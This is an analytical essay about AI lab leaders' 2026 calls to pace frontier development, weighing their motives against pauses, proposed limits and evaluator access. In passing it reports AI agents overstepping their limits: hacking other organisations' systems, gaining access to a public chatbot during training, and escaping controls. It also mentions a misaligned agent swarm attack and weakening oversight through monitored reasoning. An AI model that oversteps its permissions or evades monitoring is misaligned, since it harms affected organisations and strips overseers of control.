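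## 2026: leaders ask for a slower pace

In 2023 the heads of the three leading labs didn't sign a letter asking them to pause for six months, but in September 2026 all three supported slowing AI development. We can use their change of mind to test the reasons they give for building AI. We would expect someone who builds it only because a rival otherwise would to slow down when the rivals do, and someone who wants to be first to keep going and try to get further ahead.

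### The letter, the launch and the resignations

In July 2026, before their chief executives took up the subject, staff at AI labs published an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. Amodei adopted the phrase two months later and linked to the letter. That summer, AI agents at several companies acted outside the limits their developers had set, sometimes breaking into other organisations' systems, and the developers often didn't find out for months.

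On 3 September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era". According to the Cyprus Mail, the company had admitted moments earlier that it was less and less able to control or monitor its models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that week that he expected recursive self-improvement within a few years and thought nobody was prepared for it. He said OpenAI would hold back on its own, if necessary, from building larger models, but he didn't think it could solve the problem alone.

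Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old little known outside the field, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that AI labs were "gambling with our lives", and his posts spread far beyond the usual readers of AI safety news. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. His estimate is much more alarming than the 10 per cent median in the AI Impacts survey, which had no time limit and also counted outcomes short of extinction. Joe Benton, who had also just left Anthropic, told Reuters that the company was training AI systems at a scale nobody could oversee.

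### Amodei's three steps

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He thought an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months by hijacking huge numbers of computers. He asked every frontier lab to behave as if the attack had been its own fault.

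He proposed pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives independent evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
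3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and take seriously how hard it would be to verify.

Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own. Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but they don't slow anything down themselves. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

He also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so working on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from the models of 2026.

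This is a fair point about alignment research, and Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI and then pause relies on a similar one. But Amodei adds that society needs more time for public debate, and people could have used that time in 2023 too. Fewer companies would have had to agree to slow down then, and much less money depended on continuing.

Self-interest doesn't explain his earlier view very well. The pause proposed in 2023 applied only to models beyond GPT-4, so it would have given Anthropic a chance to catch up with OpenAI. By September 2026 Anthropic was at or near the front, so a slower pace would hold it back at least as much as its rivals, although it could also help Anthropic keep its position.

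Altman, Musk and Hassabis soon backed Amodei. Alberto points out in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. This promise means more than an endorsement, which requires nothing of a company until somebody asks it to act.

Two other chief executives disagreed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the industry's chips, dismissed the idea of a pause and argued that progress depends on more powerful systems. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought that each lab should set its own pace, since a lab whose models cause harm faces "significant liability". Liability gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it works badly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

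### The governments' response

Amodei's second and third steps depend on governments, and Washington and Beijing gave him little encouragement. President Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and said any slowdown would only benefit China. Alberto quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

China's state media accused Amodei of using Cold War tactics. The *Global Times* described his proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance of advanced technology. The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei wanted China to cooperate on safety while the United States kept restricting China's access to chips. But Chinese officials were themselves proposing to regulate AI, with duties for developers, official standards, security assessments and outside testing, while bills to regulate it had made little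 progress in the US Congress.

Trump made the replacement argument on behalf of the United States, and the *Global Times* treated an American call for restraint as a way of winning. If both governments continue to think like this, neither will believe that the other would slow down.

At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei writes that it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. He also welcomed a hotline for reporting AI incidents between the United States and China. A White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has since adopted a charter and is working on procedures for reporting hacks and rogue models, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. These measures should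 help officials learn about accidents, but they don't limit how fast anyone can develop AI.

The American government can hold back a model when it wants to. Inc. Russia reports that in June the government imposed export restrictions on Anthropic because it was worried about vulnerabilities in the company's Fable model, and that Anthropic temporarily closed access to the model.

Competition law makes it risky for labs to act together without a government's help. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, and a court might treat an agreement to delay new models as a violation. Amodei acknowledged the problem in September. By November, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) had published legal advice for the labs in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

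This makes it harder to judge a company's offer to slow down if its rivals do. The company may mean it, but it knows that they can't easily accept.

### Altman's three endgames

In mid-October Altman described to OpenAI's staff three ways in which the race might end. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported the meeting, and other outlets have repeated its account, which relies on unnamed sources:

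- An international agency, modelled on the one that monitors nuclear energy, audits the most powerful systems before release and keeps track of computing power. Altman reportedly favoured this.
- The leading labs merge, or work under one organisation, along the lines of CERN, the physics laboratory that many European countries share. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Hassabis.
- One developer builds a self-improving AI first and becomes so rich that it can cut its rivals off from chips, or "melt everyone else's GPUs". Altman called this the "Eliezer plan", after Yudkowsky, and said, "Obviously I think that one's terrible".

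Altman said he included the last one for completeness, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026). Nobody in the reported list simply declines to build superintelligence.

The merger is the most useful of the three for thinking about motives. Somebody who is only afraid of rivals should like it because it would remove them, while somebody who wants to be the one who builds AGI should dislike having to share the credit and the control. Altman reportedly preferred the agency, which would leave OpenAI free to win under supervision. That preference fits both motives, but it could also reflect a reasonable concern that a single merged lab would have too much power.

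Altman also complained that hardly any of the proposals for a speed limit were workable, and said OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors. OpenAI planned to decide within a year which of the paths to support. Jagran Josh's *What are Three Paths Outlined by Sam Altman for Safe AI Development?* reproduces a post from The Information about an internal effort, "pacing 2.0", to set limits on AI that can keep improving itself.

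OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have begun work on a much smaller form of cooperation, a self-regulatory body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They plan to launch it in late 2026 or early 2027 and have modeled it on the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Inc. Russia reports that the three companies still disagree about key points, and that Zuckerberg and Huang oppose the body because they think it would protect the leading companies from competition. They have a point, since companies that write their own rules tend to choose ones they can already meet. But Zuckerberg and Huang also have a commercial interest in avoiding such rules.

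### OpenAI's pause and its proposed limits

OpenAI had already paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September to improve safety and security. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of incidents, including one in which an agent got access to a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors because of the pause and couldn't know whether they applied similar standards. By November it had a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pause didn't keep it from the frontier for long.

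On 22 November Pachocki proposed a way for labs to slow down together. He wanted them to measure their progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text it hasn't seen. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(average of the log of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next)

A lower score is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, GPT-4's score of about 0.91 means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 40 per cent. A score of 0.69 would mean about 50 per cent.

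Pachocki thinks small improvements in this score can bring large, unexpected changes in what a model can do. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, a model with a score of about 0.76 began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics. OpenAI expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Pachocki also warned that AI could bring a rush of advances in training methods "as soon as 2027", so a year seems like a long time for OpenAI to spend choosing its preferred path.

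Pachocki proposed that labs agree on a score and promise not to pass it until they get much better at monitoring their models. Researchers now monitor models partly by reading the reasoning they write down before answering, and he expects that to become less reliable. Altman supported the proposal. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that Pachocki didn't specify what improvement in monitoring would be enough or who would verify it.

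A more basic problem is that the measure covers only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though the later model came out almost three years after the first and was far more capable. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years. Labs also divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, which would help, but the labs would have to agree on those too.

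Eight days later Altman and Brockman set out the principle behind the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities, with the limits rising as safety methods improve. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. They asked other leading developers to make the same commitment, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

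This is the clearest statement yet from OpenAI's leaders that they could accept never reaching their goal. But they didn't say what they would do if a rival was about to build superintelligence without keeping control of it. The commitment wouldn't change much if OpenAI would then hurry to build its own. If it would still refuse, its leaders no longer accept the replacement argument in the case where people most often use it.

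### Anthropic's delay and the five principles

Amodei published his second essay on pacing a few hours before Altman and Brockman's post. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he said he believes AI can be built safely. In the same passage, he promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever lost that belief.

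He then proposed five principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest account of the details:

| Principle | What Amodei wants the law to require | What Anthropic has done by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess a frontier model before release, and also when starting to train it or use it internally; disclose serious incidents | Publishes reports that cover some models it uses only internally |
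| Testing and audits | Government or licensed testers examine models, and officials can block training, internal use or release | Invited METR to review internal data and interview staff |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's | Has begun working with them |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one; officials can extend the wait | Is trying a 14-day wait |
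| Pacing | Officials can block a model that reaches a capability threshold without matching safety and security | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

He argued that any federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also argued that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed every rule.

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Amodei says the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. These transfers may matter more than the delay if they last beyond January.

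Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over a rival, and between about an eighth and a quarter of a 6 to 12 month lead over Chinese models.

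The delay looks smaller when compared with Anthropic's speed. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, even if all work stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would still make about 1.8 times last year's progress over a full year. Not all work has stopped, since the company is continuing smaller research projects.

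The 14-day wait is Anthropic's first attempt to limit the pace of development. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait two weeks before using that model to make later ones more capable. During that time, it can still use the model for safety research if it considers the model safe enough. Suppose a lab finishes such a model every four months (an invented figure). Two weeks would be about 12 per cent of the time between models, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants from everyone would be 50 to 75 per cent.

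Zvi supports most of these principles but doubts they would have much effect. A company could write a risk report that satisfies the law but reveals little. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another as its real policy. He also thinks labs haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If he is right, Anthropic and OpenAI have not yet completed even the one step they agreed to take without waiting for anyone else.

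### Testing the three reasons

If each leader had only one motive, we would expect the following:

| Motive | If rivals slow down | If rivals keep going |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of rivals | Slow down | Keep going |
| Wish to be first | Keep going | Keep going |
| Hope of abundance | Slow down if the extra safety is worth the wait | Much the same |

Fear of rivals and the wish to be first lead to different behaviour only when rivals slow down. For most of 2026 no lab could be sure that the others were slowing down. Much of the year's evidence therefore fits both motives, including OpenAI's release of Astra in September, Altman's remark about not losing ground, and Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2 in November, two months after Amodei called for a slower pace.

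OpenAI's September pause came closest to testing whether Anthropic's leaders were racing only because OpenAI was. If they were, the pause gave them a reason to ease off. Anthropic still released a new model on 9 November, and it delayed training the next one for reasons Amodei didn't connect with OpenAI. This looks a little more like wanting to lead than reacting to OpenAI. But the pause followed a security incident, so Anthropic may have thought OpenAI was just fixing a problem and would resume soon. Releasing a finished model also speeds up progress less than training a stronger one.

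The conditional offers fit fear of rivals better than a desire to win. Amodei accepts a wait of two weeks for Anthropic alone and asks for two or three months if the law binds everyone. A long wait would do the most harm to the company whose new model is furthest ahead, so someone who mainly wanted to win should oppose it. Altman and Pachocki's limits would also restrain the leader first. But a company gives up nothing by asking for a law that Congress may never pass, and one that expects to fall behind would benefit from a limit on the leader.

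Each company's decision to stop training while its rivals carried on is harder to explain as an attempt to beat them or to be first. The simplest explanation is that the leaders were afraid of what their own models might do, as they say they are. But stopping can also help the company. Better security protects Anthropic's lead from thieves, and OpenAI had to fix the failures that let its agents escape. Both companies also needed to keep increasingly uneasy employees, because if many safety-minded researchers had followed Coxon, the labs might have lost more than six weeks' work.

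Money is also hard to rule out as a motive, because the delay doesn't seem to have cost the founders anything on the day Amodei announced it. Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9 per cent, that day, which made the founders' shares worth about $7 billion more. Investors may have been responding to another part of the essay, where Amodei wrote that Anthropic was using Claude to replace software it had bought from other companies. Shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

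People who want abundance can still support a short delay. At today's death rate, pausing all AI development for six weeks would be worthwhile for people alive now if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.1 percentage points. Anthropic's delay will hold up the whole field by less than six weeks, so an even smaller reduction in risk would justify it.

A permanent halt is a better test of how much abundance matters. Zvi wants Amodei to answer Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer took part. Fear of authoritarian states would then no longer be a reason to continue, but Amodei's other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, would still apply. He hasn't answered directly, but he calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible.

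Altman and Brockman wrote on the same day that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and Musk had said in July that he probably wouldn't press a stop button. Fear of rivals may therefore explain much of these leaders' hurry, but some of the reasons each of them gives for building AI would still apply without rivals.

Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work in January. If OpenAI has pulled ahead by then, a leader who wanted to be first would start training, and so would one who mainly feared OpenAI. Neither motive would easily explain another delay if the evaluators could confirm that Anthropic had been ready to start. If OpenAI also postponed its next model, Amodei would finally have to decide how to respond to a rival slowing down.
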